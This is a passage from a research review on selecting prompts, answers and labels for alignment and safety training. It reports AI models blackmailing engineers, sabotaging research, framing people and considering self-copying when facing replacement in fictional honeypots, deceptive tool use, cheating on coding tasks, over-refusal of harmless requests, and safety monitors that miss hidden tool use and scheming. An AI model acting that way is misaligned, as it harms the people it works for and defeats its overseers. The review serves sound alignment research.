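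The order among the best methods is much less certain. On Llama, DOG-DPO led reward-model selection by only half a point, and Zhang and colleagues report only one random seed and no spread between runs. When they changed which dataset supplied the shared directions, individual attack scores moved by up to 1.5 points, which they attribute to random variation they did not measure. DOG-DPO's lead over the other methods that need no extra training run was larger with 10,000 pairs, at 4.8 points on Llama and 3.3 on Gemma. The difficulty filter's utility scores look wrong, because they are identical for the two models at both budgets.

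Random selection achieved most of the improvement on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 trained with LoRA. Random selection cut one attack's success rate from 81.7% to 6.5%, and DOG-DPO cut it to 0.2%. On 200 WildJailbreak prompts, attacks succeeded 51% of the time before training, 7% after random selection and 3.5% after DOG-DPO, so the two methods differed by seven prompts. Selection by a language-model judge did worse than random selection on all four tests.

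DOG-DPO reduces computing time but not the number of labels needed, because it selects from pairs that are already labelled. Computing the representations took 16 to 24 minutes on four GPUs, and selection took less than 15 seconds. Selection and training together took about one hour for Gemma and two for Llama, compared with 6.5 and 13 hours to train on the whole pool.

### Selecting by safety features

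Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features*, chose SFT prompts with a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a model's internal activity into many separate features, some of which match recognisable concepts such as financial fraud. They counted a feature as safety-related if it was active more often in safety prompts than in Alpaca's general instructions. Their rule then repeatedly picks the prompt with the highest value of

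new safety features covered / number of words

For example, a 17-word request that adds 34 new features scores 2.0, and a 212-word request that adds 106 new features scores 0.5. Without the division by length, the rule favours long prompts, many of which are jailbreaks.

To test the rule, the researchers selected 1,200 prompts in five ways from TRIDENT-Core, a set of 26,000 safety examples. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model that had learned to follow instructions from Alpaca but had no safety training. Averaged over six tests, the model gave unsafe answers 8.9% of the time with their rule, 10.9% without the division by length, 12.2% with clustering and 13.1% with random selection.

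The fifth selection covered as few safety features as possible and averaged 13.2%, almost the same as random selection. Li and colleagues take this as evidence that coverage matters, but if coverage were the main cause, the fifth selection should have been clearly worse than random. They also chose training settings that bring out differences between selections and didn't report false refusals for this comparison.

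The final dataset, Less is Safer, has 2,400 examples. Half pair a safe answer with a harmful request that the rule selected from a related dataset, TRIDENT-Edge. The other half are harmless requests that look harmful. To make these, one model rewrites a harmless prompt until a safety classifier flags it and a second model confirms that it is still harmless. A human reviewer judged 91% of a sample of 200 suitable.

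This approach combines the diverse and safety-hedged strategies by spreading the prompts reserved for refusals across many kinds of risk. The researchers also add contrast examples, and the classifier step makes that half of the set hard cases. The next table compares these components separately on the same Llama model, using averages over six safety tests and five tests of false refusals.

| Training examples | Unsafe answers | Harmless requests refused |
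|---|---|---|
| 2,400 from TRIDENT-Edge, random | 2.3% | 52.0% |
| 2,400 from TRIDENT-Edge, chosen by features | 2.1% | 56.5% |
| 2,400 harmless lookalikes | 27.4% | 18.1% |
| Less is Safer: 1,200 chosen by features and 1,200 lookalikes | 4.4% | 27.7% |
| 2,400 from WildTeaming's dataset, random | 17.7% | 36.8% |
| All 262,000 from WildTeaming's dataset | 10.8% | 28.5% |

The first two rows compare selection rules on the same pool at the same size. The feature rule reduced unsafe answers by only 0.2 points and raised false refusals by more than four points. Nearly all the advantage of Less is Safer over random TRIDENT-Edge examples came from giving half the budget to harmless lookalikes, which roughly halved false refusals but made the model somewhat less safe. The pattern was similar on the 9-billion-parameter Qwen 3.5, where Less is Safer gave 9.7% unsafe answers and 15.9% false refusals,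 compared with 5.1% and 35.4% for random examples.

A smaller experiment tested how to divide 2,000 examples between harmful requests and harmless lookalikes. With 1,000 of each, the model gave unsafe answers to 1.55% of held-out harmful requests and refused 2.2% of held-out lookalikes. With 1,400 harmful requests and 600 lookalikes, the rates were 1.15% and 5.0%. The test prompts came from the same sources as the training prompts, so both rates would probably be higher on prompts from other sources. But a developer can use this kind of trial to choose the split before buying more labels.

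### What each experiment compares

Few of these comparisons are between two of the four strategies. Most compare one strategy with random selection or vary the selection within a single kind of data.

| Experiment | Strategies compared | Data and training | Evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandia and colleagues | Hard cases, diverse, random | Three question sets and Tülu 3; SFT | Accuracy on task tests |
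| *Selecting Diverse SFT Traces Improves Post-RL Generalization* | Diverse and random, within a set concentrated on reasoning | Maths, code and science; SFT, then reinforcement learning | General benchmarks |
| Oh and colleagues | Hard cases (uncertain prompts) and random | HH and UltraFeedback; online DPO | Win rate and general benchmarks |
| Melikidze and colleagues | Difficult comparisons, clear comparisons, random | UltraFeedback and three other prompt sets; DPO and reward models | Four skill and chat tests; RewardBench 2 |
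| Qi and colleagues | Difficult comparisons, diverse, random | Four preference datasets; DPO and reward models | AlpacaEval 2 and RewardBench |
| Zhang and colleagues (DOG-DPO) | Diverse, difficulty filter, random, all within safety data | Five safety datasets; DPO | Attacks, truthfulness, toxicity, false refusals |
| Li and colleagues (Less is Safer) | Diverse and random within safety data; with and without contrast examples | TRIDENT, OR-Bench and WildTeaming; SFT | Unsafe answers and false refusals |

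No published experiment appears to compare all four strategies on a broad alignment audit. None of the experiments in the table compares a concentrated set with a general diverse set at the same labelling budget, and none tests for deception, sabotage or misuse of tools. The two safety studies start from pools containing only safety data, so they can help a developer fill a reserved share but not decide how much of a general set to reserve. The largest model with a stated size in these comparisons has 9 billion parameters, and Oh and colleagues leave open whether random selection would remain as competitive on models with 70 billion or more.

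## Whether the prompts or the responses and labels make the difference

Prompts are used in training together with answers or labels. When researchers replace one set of prompts with another, the answers and labels usually change too, so they may be responsible for a difference in results that seems to come from the prompts. In the DataRx experiments, for example, Aegis and BeaverTails differed in their answers as well as their prompts. Answers can also matter a great deal when the prompts stay the same, as Melikidze and colleagues found when they varied only which two answers a judge compared.

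### Changing one part at a time

In *AIR*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how much the scoring method, the prompts and the answer pairs each contribute. They trained the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 SFT model with DPO on answers from 17 open models. A larger model scored the answers from 0 to 9. Better scoring raised the average over six benchmarks by 1.78 points, better prompt selection by 1.07, and better pair selection by 2.46. Prompt selection therefore accounted for about a fifth of the total gain.

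That fifth is a rough figure. All the prompts came from two general collections, so the experiment compared similar prompts and didn't test what happens when a whole kind of request is missing. The best pairing rule also required a difference of 2 or 3 points between the answers. A prompt with no such pair would drop out, so this rule probably changed the set of prompts as well.

The instructions to the judge had a large effect. With the same prompts and the same number of pairs, six ways of asking for scores gave averages from 40.3 to 43.5. Asking the judge to score each answer separately worked best, and asking it to compare two answers using detailed guidelines worked worst. The judge was a language model, so this ranking of methods may not hold for human labellers.

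Guo and colleagues preferred prompts with high preference variance, while He and colleagues preferred prompts on which different models' answers got similar scores. This seems like opposite advice, but the source of the answers may explain the conflict. A wide spread of scores among answers from many models may only mean that a weak model failed. If all the answers come from the model being trained, a wide spread shows that the model does well only some of the time and still has something to learn. If this is right, whether a prompt is worth labelling depends on which models will answer it.

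### More prompts or more answers to each

A developer with a fixed budget can buy labels for many prompts with two answers each, or fewer prompts with more answers. *Scaling Data Diversity for Fine-Tuning Language Models in Human Alignment* (Song, Yu and colleagues, 2024) compared the two using prompts from HH. Each prompt came with two answers, and the researchers added two more from the older models Curie and Alpaca. A reward model then ranked all the answers.

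They trained two models with SFT on the top-ranked answer and, separately, with preference ranking optimization (PRO). PRO trains the model to favour the best answer over all the others, then the second-best over those below it, and so on. The table shows average scores from a second reward model. The first three score columns are based on 48,000 answers each, and the last is based on 12,000.

| Training | 24,000 prompts, 2 answers each | 16,000 prompts, 3 each | 12,000 prompts, 4 each | 3,000 prompts, 4 each |
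|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRO, OPT 1.3B | 53.78 | 54.67 | 55.30 | 54.19 |
| SFT, OPT 1.3B | 52.63 | 54.18 | 55.06 | 53.03 |
| PRO, LLaMA 7B | 55.16 | 55.89 | 57.50 | 55.35 |
| SFT, LLaMA 7B | 54.63 | 55.53 | 56.13 | 56.14 |

Halving the prompts and doubling the answers to each raised every score by 1.5 to 2.4 points. The budget here is measured in answers, and four ranked answers give six comparisons while two give one. The set with 12,000 prompts therefore contains 72,000 comparisons, three times as many as the set with 24,000 prompts. But the last column has only 18,000 comparisons and still scores slightly higher than the first in every row, so the extra comparisons can't explain the whole result.

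The SFT rows point to another explanation. SFT doesn't use the comparisons, so its gain must come from better answers to imitate. The best of four answers is usually better than the best of two, especially when the extra two come from different models. The reward models used for ranking and testing also both came from OpenAssistant, so they may share preferences. Song and colleagues report that GPT-4's judgements agreed with the scores, which makes it less likely that shared preferences produced the whole effect.

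The same paper proposes a formula for prompt diversity:

D = (distinct 2-grams / all 2-grams) × √(number of prompts)

A 2-gram is a pair of adjacent tokens. The first factor falls when prompts repeat one another's wording, and the square root reflects diminishing returns from adding prompts. A random set of 12,000 prompts had a diversity of 18.86, which implies that about 17% of its 2-grams were distinct.

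Average scores rose almost linearly with D, but Song and colleagues chose the square root to suit this dataset, and scores that level off as prompts accumulate will look straighter against a square root whatever the wording of the prompts. Their direct test of diversity, in which they added 6,000 prompts that shared as little wording as possible with the original 6,000, gave a much weaker result. D rose from 18.86 to 19.75, and the score rose by an average of 0.25 points over six comparisons, though it fell in one of them. With 12,000 prompts, increasing the answers per prompt from two to four raised the score by 2.5 points with PRO and 2.8 with SFT.

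In *Does RLHF Scale?*, Hou, Du and colleagues (2024) reached the opposite conclusion about reward models for maths. They had about 11,000 questions with up to 40 solutions to each. They first varied the number of solutions per question, using 5, 10, 20 or 40 for all the questions. They also varied the number of questions, from an eighth of them to the full set, with 40 solutions to each. The smallest training set from each method had about 55,000 solutions, either five to each of 11,000 questions or 40 to each of 1,375.

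To test a reward model, the researchers had a 9-billion-parameter chat model write 4 or 64 solutions to each of 500 maths problems, then checked whether the solution the reward model scored highest was correct. For a given number of training solutions, using more questions consistently gave higher accuracy than using more solutions per question, and the advantage was larger when the reward model chose from 64 solutions. With 40 training solutions per question, accuracy rose almost linearly as the researchers added training questions.

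### Why the two experiments could disagree

The simplest explanation is that the two studies tested different numbers of answers per prompt. Song and colleagues went from two to four, and Hou and colleagues went from five to 40. A third or fourth answer may show the model something new, while a fortieth solution to the same problem probably repeats an earlier mistake. Both results would follow if returns fell steeply after the first few answers. In that case, a developer should collect perhaps four or five answers per prompt and use the rest of the budget for new prompts.

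The experiments also trained different things. Song and colleagues trained a policy, which benefits directly from a better answer to imitate. A reward model has to recognise errors, and errors in maths depend heavily on the problem, whereas preferences about tone or harmfulness recur across many prompts, so fewer prompts may be enough to teach them. Song and colleagues also took their extra answers from new models, while Hou and colleagues sampled more solutions from one model family.

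Hou and colleagues' results for policy training are closer to those of Song and colleagues. With a 9-billion-parameter reward model, PPO raised the policy's MATH score from 48.2 to 51.4 when the policy wrote four answers to each prompt, and to 52.8 when it wrote sixteen. In a run with more than 200,000 prompts, adding prompts improved performance quickly at first and then hardly at all. Hou and colleagues recommend collecting as many diverse prompts as possible for the reward model but only a moderate number of good ones for the policy.

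Both experiments are old and used small or outdated models. Neither used human labels for the added answers, so they didn't measure what human labeling would cost. Reading one prompt and ranking four answers takes a person less time than reading two prompts with two answers each. The tests also used the same kinds of prompt as the training data, so they don't show whether more prompts would have helped on unfamiliar requests.

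Later work found that the benefit of extra answers depends on how the developer pairs them. *Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025) sorted each prompt's answers into seven levels of reward and built 21 preference datasets from different combinations of levels. DPO worked best when the rejected answer scored about two standard deviations below the prompt's average. With that rule, performance rose steadily as the number of answers grew, but with a conventional way of choosing pairs it did not.

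### The same harmful prompts with different refusals

The cleanest evidence about answers comes from *Refuse without Refusal*, which pairs the same harmful prompts with different answers. The researchers took 256 harmful prompts and their answers from Bianchi and colleagues' dataset and had a language model rewrite each answer in three forms: a bare refusal, such as "I'm sorry, but I cannot assist you with that request"; a rationale, which explains what is wrong with the requested action without stating that the model declines; and a combination of the two. They mixed each version with 1,024 general examples from Alpaca and trained four base models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, using SFT with LoRA.

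They then repeated the experiment with up to 2,048 harmful prompts. The table shows the share of harmless XSTest prompts that the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 answered for each of the three forms, including the statement-only results given earlier.

| Safety examples | Statement only | Rationale only | Both | Gap between rationale and statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 48% | 71% | 39% | 23 points |
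| 512 | 32% | 75% | 37% | 43 points |
| 1,024 | 24% | 71% | 36% | 47 points |
| 2,048 | 16% | 70% | 35% | 54 points |

None of these models answered more than 3% of the harmful requests in AdvBench. Using eight times as many harmful prompts lowered the score on harmless requests by 32 points for the model trained on statements, but by only one point for the model trained on rationales. The damage came from the answers attached to the harmful prompts, though a developer who saw only the first result might blame the number of prompts.

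The gap grew less on the other models. Between 256 and 2,048 examples, it rose from 19 to 27 points on Mistral and from 18 to 20 on Gemma 2, and it stayed at 34 on Qwen 2.5. Adding harmful prompts also lowered the share of harmless prompts that Gemma and Qwen answered by 8 to 11 points, even when the harmful prompts were paired with the better answers, the rationales.

Models trained on rationales were not always as safe as those trained on statements. On a second set of harmful requests, with 512 safety examples, Mistral and Gemma answered 12% and 11% after training on rationales, compared with 2% and 0% after training on statements. With 2,048 examples, both models trained on rationales answered 4%. But on four sets that included jailbreaks, the Llama model trained on 256 rationales answered 20% of requests on average, compared with 25% for the one trained on statements.

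Rationales are longer than statements, so the researchers also trained on only the first sentence of each rationale. The Llama model still answered 74% of the XSTest prompts, which rules out length as the main cause. A fixed opening seems to matter more. When they put "Thank you for asking!" before every rationale, the share of prompts answered fell from 71% to 44%, although the phrase is not a refusal. Asked how to fix a cracked pipe, the model trained with this opening advised calling a plumber, while the model trained on rationales alone gave instructions for using epoxy putty. Training on fifteen different wordings of the refusal statement, each followed by a rationale, gave a share of 55%, which is better than with one repeated wording but worse than with no statement.

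Another test tied the effect to particular words. The researchers kept the same 256 prompts and added refusal statements only to answers whose prompts contained a chosen word, which changed about 51 answers. With "steal" as the chosen word, the Llama model answered 52% of harmless prompts containing it, down from 64%. With other chosen words, that figure was between 64% and 70%. This fits Xue and colleagues' account of refusal triggers, and it also suggests that the wording of the answer affects how strongly a harmless feature becomes linked to refusal.

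*Shallow Preference Signals* (2025) suggests that openings matter in preference training too. With only the first quarter to half of each answer in a preference dataset, DPO on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 gave nearly the same results as with the full answers. If most of the signal comes early in an answer, a labeller who prefers answers that begin with an apology could teach the model to apologise, whatever the rest of the answer contains. Nobody has yet used preference labels to repeat the comparison of statements and rationales.

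### What the labels in the Helpful and Harmless dataset teach

A dataset's name describes the purpose of its prompts, which can differ from what its labels teach. In *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024) audited HH, whose harmlessness part contains about 42,000 comparisons. Anthropic had asked crowdworkers to draw harmful answers out of a model and then to mark the more harmful of two answers. The auditors read a random 10% of the conversations that the crowdworkers had preferred and sorted the model's behaviour into three groups:

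- 11.8% were acceptable, because the model refused or explained why the subject was harmful
- 44.5% were unhelpful, because the model misunderstood, repeated the question or wrote nonsense
- 43.7% were harmful, and the crowdworker had chosen them only because the alternative was worse

If a developer filled the 1,000 reserved places of the safety-hedged set with comparisons like these, only about 118 of the preferred answers would show the behaviour it wanted. Each conversation had one annotator, so the exact shares are uncertain. Kumar and colleagues found far fewer unsafe preferred answers in HH using an automated check, but they also included helpfulness prompts. The prompts also varied in quality, with some asking about violent crime and one asking whether time flows only forward.

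To see what models learn from this data, Chehbouni and colleagues trained three older models with SFT on the preferred answers and then with DPO. Models trained only on the helpfulness part refused almost nothing. The table gives results for models trained on the full dataset and on a version without the prompts that contained any of 50 identity terms, such as "Muslim" or "young".

| Model | Full set: harmless XSTest prompts refused | Full set: harmful prompts refused | Filtered set: harmless prompts refused | Filtered set: harmful prompts refused |
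|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 large | 33.7% | 61.2% | 23.2% | 49.2% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 16.0% | 44.2% | 17.2% | 39.3% |
| OPT 2.7B | 26.0% | 62.5% | 21.4% | 59.3% |

The full dataset seems to have made the models much safer, but these figures overstate how well the models learned to recognise harm. The auditors detected refusals by searching for phrases such as "I'm sorry", and the trained models often apologised for not understanding the question. The word "sorry" appeared in 20% of GPT-2's answers after training on the full set and in 0.1% after training on the helpfulness part. The models had apparently learned to imitate the failed answers that crowdworkers preferred to harmful ones.

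The filtered set shows that the prompts still mattered. Terms such as "Muslim" and "Jewish" appeared more often in the harmlessness part than in the helpfulness part, and the models learned to associate some groups with refusal. GPT-2 refused 92% of harmless prompts that mentioned African Americans but only 20% of those that mentioned older people. Removing the prompts with identity terms reduced refusals for nearly all the groups tested. This also removed the answers and labels attached to those prompts, and the models refused fewer harmful requests too, so the comparison does not completely isolate the effect of the prompts. But better answers alone might not have fixed the association, since even a well-written refusal could link a group's name to refusing.

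### What a fair test of prompt selection would control

A fair test has to change the prompts and the answers independently. The simplest design combines each of two prompt sets with each of two ways of answering and labelling them, which makes four training sets. *Refuse without Refusal* uses a design of this kind, with 256 or 2,048 harmful prompts and either statements or rationales as answers. On Llama, adding prompts had a large effect with one kind of answer and almost none with the other. Anthropic's experiment tests the effect of changing the responses by rewriting them while keeping the prompts fixed. No study in this literature combines both a diverse and a concentrated prompt set with each of two labelling rules.

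*Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) also separates the choice of prompts from the choice of answers, using two tasks. In the first, each of 1,000 prompts has two answers and the method selects 175 prompts to label, so any gain must come from choosing prompts together with their existing answers. In the second, each prompt has eight answers and the method selects which two to compare, so any gain must come from choosing answers.

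The experiments in this section suggest several further controls:

- **Answers:** The same models should write the same number of answers to every prompt, with the same sampling settings and the same rule for forming pairs.
- **Labels:** The same labellers should follow the same instructions, and researchers should read a random sample from each set to check what the preferred answers teach.
- **Budget:** Researchers should report prompts, answers and comparisons separately, because Song and colleagues' sets were equal by one count and differed threefold by another.
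- **Training length:** Each set should get the same number of training steps, or the researchers should compare the best checkpoints. Guo and colleagues found that training on all of UltraFeedback peaked after about 64% of the data, so a comparison with the end of that run would have flattered their smaller selection.
- **Scoring:** A judge unrelated to the one that labelled the training answers should score the results, since a model can learn a judge's habits from either its choice of prompts or its choice of answers.

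Using the same labelling instructions throughout can put one set of prompts at a disadvantage. A rule that rewards complete answers suits coding requests but could teach the model to comply with harmful ones, as InstructGPT's labelling rule might have. Researchers could test each set under both a common rule and the rule that suits it best. The common rule would isolate the effect of the prompts, and the tailored rule would show how well each strategy works when a developer carries it out properly.

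## Whether alignment learned in one setting carries over to another

Developers need to know whether good behaviour learned in chat persists when the model has tools. Even a well-controlled comparison of prompt sets would not show this if it tested models only in chat.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, argue against assuming that alignment learned in one setting carries over to another. They criticise tests in which researchers describe a situation to a model and ask what it would do. In their example, a model learns from a short prompt that its company will replace it tomorrow and that it could secretly copy itself, and then has to say whether it will. An agent in the same position would receive the raw contents of a workspace, with lunch plans, a fire safety policy, gossip about benchmarks and one cheerful email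 about an update. It would have to work out that the email meant it was being replaced and that it could copy itself.

The two cases differ in what the model reads, what it can do, how its surroundings respond and how it processes the information. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young argue that alignment training has the same weakness as the tests. They accept that their argument is preliminary and that the question is empirical. Experiments from Anthropic and OpenAI now provide some evidence on it.

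### Why Claude 4 blackmailed engineers

Kutasov and colleagues considered three explanations for the blackmail in Anthropic's fictional scenarios. The safety training might have accidentally rewarded such behaviour, training for other skills might have had a bad side effect, or the safety training might not have covered situations like these. They favour the third explanation because almost all of Claude 4's alignment data came from chats without tools. They suggest that where training gives no guidance, the model falls back on what it learned in pretraining, so it treats the scenario as the opening of a dramatic story and acts as AIs often do in such stories.

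Some of their evidence fits this explanation well. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, so its safety training may have been partly tied to the Claude character. In a smaller model, alignment also improved during reinforcement learning, which counts against the idea that the rewards were teaching misconduct. But that run used only environments aimed at harmlessness, so it can't rule out that training for other skills causes misconduct as a side effect. Also, fixing a problem with new data doesn't prove that missing data caused it.

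If the explanation is right, more chat refusals would have helped little. A developer who reserved 1,000 comparisons for harmful chat requests could choose every one well and still have little control over how the model behaves with tools.

### Training on near-copies of the test

Anthropic's researchers first tried training on scenarios like those in the test. They had Claude write tens of thousands of situations in which an assistant has a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it, such as sabotaging a rival AI. A language model removed transcripts in which the assistant misbehaved, and the researchers used SFT on the remaining 10,000 or so, which totaled about 30 million tokens.

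Three honeypot evaluations gave Claude Sonnet 4 chances to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. Training it on thousands of examples of the right behaviour in very similar situations only reduced its misbehaviour across the three from 22% to 15%.

Selecting transcripts by their scores from Anthropic's preference model, the reward model the company used for RLHF, worked even less well. Kutasov and colleagues think this model was poorly calibrated for such situations. This matters to anyone buying preference labels, because a reward model trained on chat may score an agent unreliably in the situations where the developer most needs guidance.

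Changing the answers helped much more. The researchers added an instruction to the system prompt when they generated each answer, then removed it before training. The best instruction asked the model to think carefully about the role of AI agents, be transparent, oppose deception and leave final decisions to people. The resulting answers discussed the ethics of the situation, whereas many of the original ones just did the task. Training on the new answers cut the rate to about 3%, and a larger set of 85 million tokens cut it to about 1%.

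The researchers repeated some of the comparisons with 8,000 transcripts in each set and got similar results, so the amount of data doesn't explain the difference between the kinds of answer.

### Advice on other people's dilemmas

A low score after such training could just mean that the model has learned to handle this kind of test. Kutasov and colleagues therefore built a set of prompts in which the user faces the dilemma and asks the assistant for advice. The user has a reasonable goal but could reach it by breaking a norm or avoiding oversight. The assistant takes no actions and has nothing at stake.

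In one example, a security architect for a power grid complains that staff must approve any automatic defence affecting more than 10% of the network's capacity. Attackers are exploiting the delay, so the architect asks what the new threshold should be. The assistant declines to choose a number, because the decision belongs to people who know the grid and are accountable for the consequences. It then suggests ways to speed up approval and to allow automatic responses that are easy to reverse.

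The researchers made each example in six steps:

1. Divide Anthropic's constitution, the document that describes how Claude should behave, into sections.
2. Generate difficult situations that relate to a section.
3. Have Claude draft a prompt for each situation.
4. Have Claude review and rewrite the prompt.
5. Generate an answer under an added instruction to follow the constitution.
6. Have Claude review the conversation alongside the relevant section and rewrite the answer.

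Three million tokens of this data matched the result from 85 million tokens of near-copies of the test. The table gives the share of honeypot scenarios in which Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved after each kind of SFT.

| Training data | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 22% |
| Scenarios like the test, good behaviour only | 30 million | 15% |
| Scenarios like the test, answers with ethical reasoning | 30 million | about 3% |
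| Larger set of the same kind | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice on users' dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |
| Advice, without rewriting the prompts | about 3 million | 2% |
| Advice, without rewriting the answers | about 3 million | 19% |

Training on the advice set also gave the best overall score for misaligned behaviour on a broader audit, an older version of Anthropic's automated alignment assessment, ahead of both sets of near-copies. Anthropic's released models show a similar contrast. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on scenarios like the test, almost never blackmailed anyone in the evaluation, but in situations far from its training data it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training. The released models differ in many other ways, so the experiment is better evidence.

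This result weakens the strongest reading of Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young's argument, because training on conversations without tools changed how the model used tools. It doesn't show that ordinary chat data would have the same effect.

### What the advice experiment says about the four strategies

The advice set and the near-copies differed in more than their prompts. Both were answered under an added instruction, but the post describes a rewriting step only for the advice answers. Before that step, the advice set gave a rate of 19%, compared with 3% for the near-copies. The near-copies had ten times as many tokens, so this doesn't show that their prompts were better. But the advice prompts alone didn't produce the improvement.

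A fair test would use the same number of tokens from both sets and rewrite their answers in the same way. It would also include three million tokens of ordinary mixed requests with equally careful answers. Kutasov and colleagues report no such test, so we can't tell from their result how much of the benefit comes from advice prompts and how much from good answers to almost any prompt.

The experiment still bears on all four strategies. Training on near-copies of a test the model fails is a form of hard-case selection. It nearly eliminated the targeted failures, but only with well-reasoned answers and far more data than the advice set needed. Anthropic's researchers acknowledge that a developer worried about one known jailbreak could reasonably use this method. But they thought blackmail was a symptom of a wider problem, and near-copies were a poor choice for fixing that.

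The advice set is closer to a concentrated set than to a diverse one, because every prompt makes the same kind of request, even though the subjects range from power grids to copyright. Its success is therefore as much evidence for prompts that call for general reasons as it is for variety. When an assistant explains why an engineer shouldn't bypass an approval process, it gives a reason that applies equally to its own conduct. Writing a correct sorting function involves no such reason, so the result offers little support for concentrating labels on code.

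For preference labels, this would mean comparing the reasons in each answer as well as the conclusions. Two answers may both reject blackmailing an engineer, one because another tactic would work better and the other because coercion is wrong. A labeller who looks only at the action would rate them equally. The post reports similar effects from reinforcement learning on the same prompts but gives no figures, and nobody has published a version with human comparisons.

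The evidence has considerable limits because all the results come from one company's models, mostly small or medium-sized, and the main measure is based on three fictional scenarios. Anthropic has used the general approach in every model since Opus 4.5, combining documents about the constitution, SFT on difficult questions and varied reinforcement learning environments. The post does not give the proportions, so another developer couldn't copy the mix.

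### Tools that the model never needs

In a separate experiment, Kutasov and colleagues tested variety more directly, using reinforcement learning on an early version of Claude Sonnet 4. They started with harmful requests and jailbreaks on many topics, most with no system prompt or only a short one. They kept every user request unchanged but added tool definitions and more varied system prompts, some of which described a situation where helping would supposedly be acceptable. The tools were never useful for the request, and a person was always present in the conversation.

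Mixing these versions into training made the model improve faster on the honeypot evaluations. The results section calls the gain small but significant, while the post's introduction says the training substantially reduced misbehaviour. The more cautious description seems safer to rely on.

This is good evidence that varying the subject of requests isn't enough. The original requests covered many topics but had a similar form, so a model could learn to associate caution with a bare chat. Adding unused tools also varies the form with very little effort, since the developer needs no new requests or working software.

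However, the experiment changed the tools and the system prompts together, so it doesn't show which mattered. Some of the new system prompts also made the requests harder to refuse, so part of the benefit may have come from the added difficulty, and variety may have contributed less than the researchers suggest.

### Five per cent of the training at OpenAI

In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) tested a similar idea using only reinforcement learning. They wrote conversations that test 15 traits, including truthfulness, openness to correction and care about risk, across 12 domains, from health to engineering. In one conversation, a user wants brighter lights on 620 warehouse robots before an important visit in 50 minutes. This would require new firmware while most of the robots are working. Answers score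 higher if they avoid updating the whole fleet for the sake of appearances and state the remaining risk.

Jagadeesh and colleagues trained one model on 95% standard data and 5% trait conversations, and a second entirely on standard data with the same amount of compute. The model with trait data did better on 44 of 53 evaluations that other teams or researchers had built independently, and its average gain across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. After correction for the number of tests, 30 improvements and three declines were significant. The model with trait data scored better on a test for deceptive tool use, although that data included no training on good conduct with tools.

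In a narrower version, the 5% consisted only of health conversations. The model still improved on 17 evaluations unrelated to health, including tests of deception and of cheating on coding tasks. When the researchers instead left out all health and science conversations, the model still improved on health evaluations. These results are the best evidence that good behaviour can spread from one subject to others, as bad behaviour does in emergent misalignment.

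They also make the case for subject variety less clear. The counts of 17 and 44 cover different sets of evaluations, so they don't show whether health data alone worked as well as the full mix. But models evidently learned something general from health conversations that call for honesty and caution, much as they did from Anthropic's advice prompts.

The health experiment replaced standard data with both different prompts and a different reward. No run used the same health prompts with an ordinary reward, so the experiment can't show how much the choice of prompts contributed. Jagadeesh and colleagues mention that OpenAI's models with a lot of health data tend to do well on alignment tests. This is weak evidence that the prompts matter, because those models also differ in other ways.

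The trait model was also harder to push into bad behaviour. Prompts that told it to adopt a harmful persona affected it less than they affected the model trained on standard data, while prompts that asked for more helpful health answers worked equally well on both. After SFT on bad medical advice, the trait model kept more of its good behaviour on unrelated tests than a comparison model did. But that comparison model had received no reinforcement learning, so this resistance might come from reinforcement learning in general.

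Jagadeesh and colleagues measured how similarly pairs of alignment evaluations ranked OpenAI models from o3 to GPT-5.5. The average correlation was only 0.107, where 1 would mean identical rankings. A single honeypot score is therefore a poor substitute for a broad audit, whichever prompts the developer used.

### More kinds of failure, but not always better detection

Research on safety monitors is less encouraging about diversity. A monitor, or guard model, reads a conversation and estimates how likely it is to be unsafe. In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) trained monitors on about 85,000 conversations built from the prompts in Anthropic's HH dataset, then tested them on seven kinds of failure that the training data left out.

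With each monitor set to flag 1% of ordinary safe conversations, a 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 monitor caught 90.8% of unsafe conversations like those in its training data, but an average of only about 31% across the seven new kinds. After training on chat data, it could recognise some new kinds of bad reply but almost no bad actions. It caught 82.7% of replies that tried to control the user, but only 2.8% of cases where an assistant hid its use of tools and none of the insecure code.

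To test whether more variety would help, the researchers added other failures to the training data. A simple before-and-after comparison would be misleading, because some failures resemble each other. Training on one type of deception about tools, for example, helped monitors catch another. So for each kind of failure, they compared two approaches:

- six monitors, each trained with one of the other kinds added, counting a conversation as caught if any of the six flagged it
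- one monitor trained with all six of the other kinds together

The single monitor clearly caught more than the six combined on hidden tool use and on scheming, where the assistant realises it is being tested and plans accordingly. In those cases, learning from the mixture must have added something beyond resemblance. The two approaches did about equally well on most of the other failures.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the mixture. Six monitors that each flag 1% of safe conversations could together flag up to 6%, and a looser threshold catches more failures. The benefit of diversity may therefore be larger than Feng and colleagues found, though they are surely right that developers shouldn't rely on it alone.

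These monitors are classifiers, so the result doesn't show how an assistant would behave after training on the same conversations. It may apply more closely to reward models, which also score conversations. A reward model that can't detect hidden tool use won't penalise it, so training won't teach the policy to avoid it.

Feng and colleagues prefer to fix this by adding a detector for unfamiliar conversations. One version measures how far a conversation lies from the training data in the monitor's internal representations. Its formula is nearly the same as the uncertainty term b in Das and colleagues' method for choosing labels. This detector raised average detection of the new kinds from about 31% to 38%, but it also flagged 98.4% of harmless conversations in Swahili. Adding 20 Swahili examples to its reference data cut that to 7.6%. A developer could use the same measure to find kinds of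 prompt the labels have missed, then buy a few examples of each.

### Therapy, advice and politics

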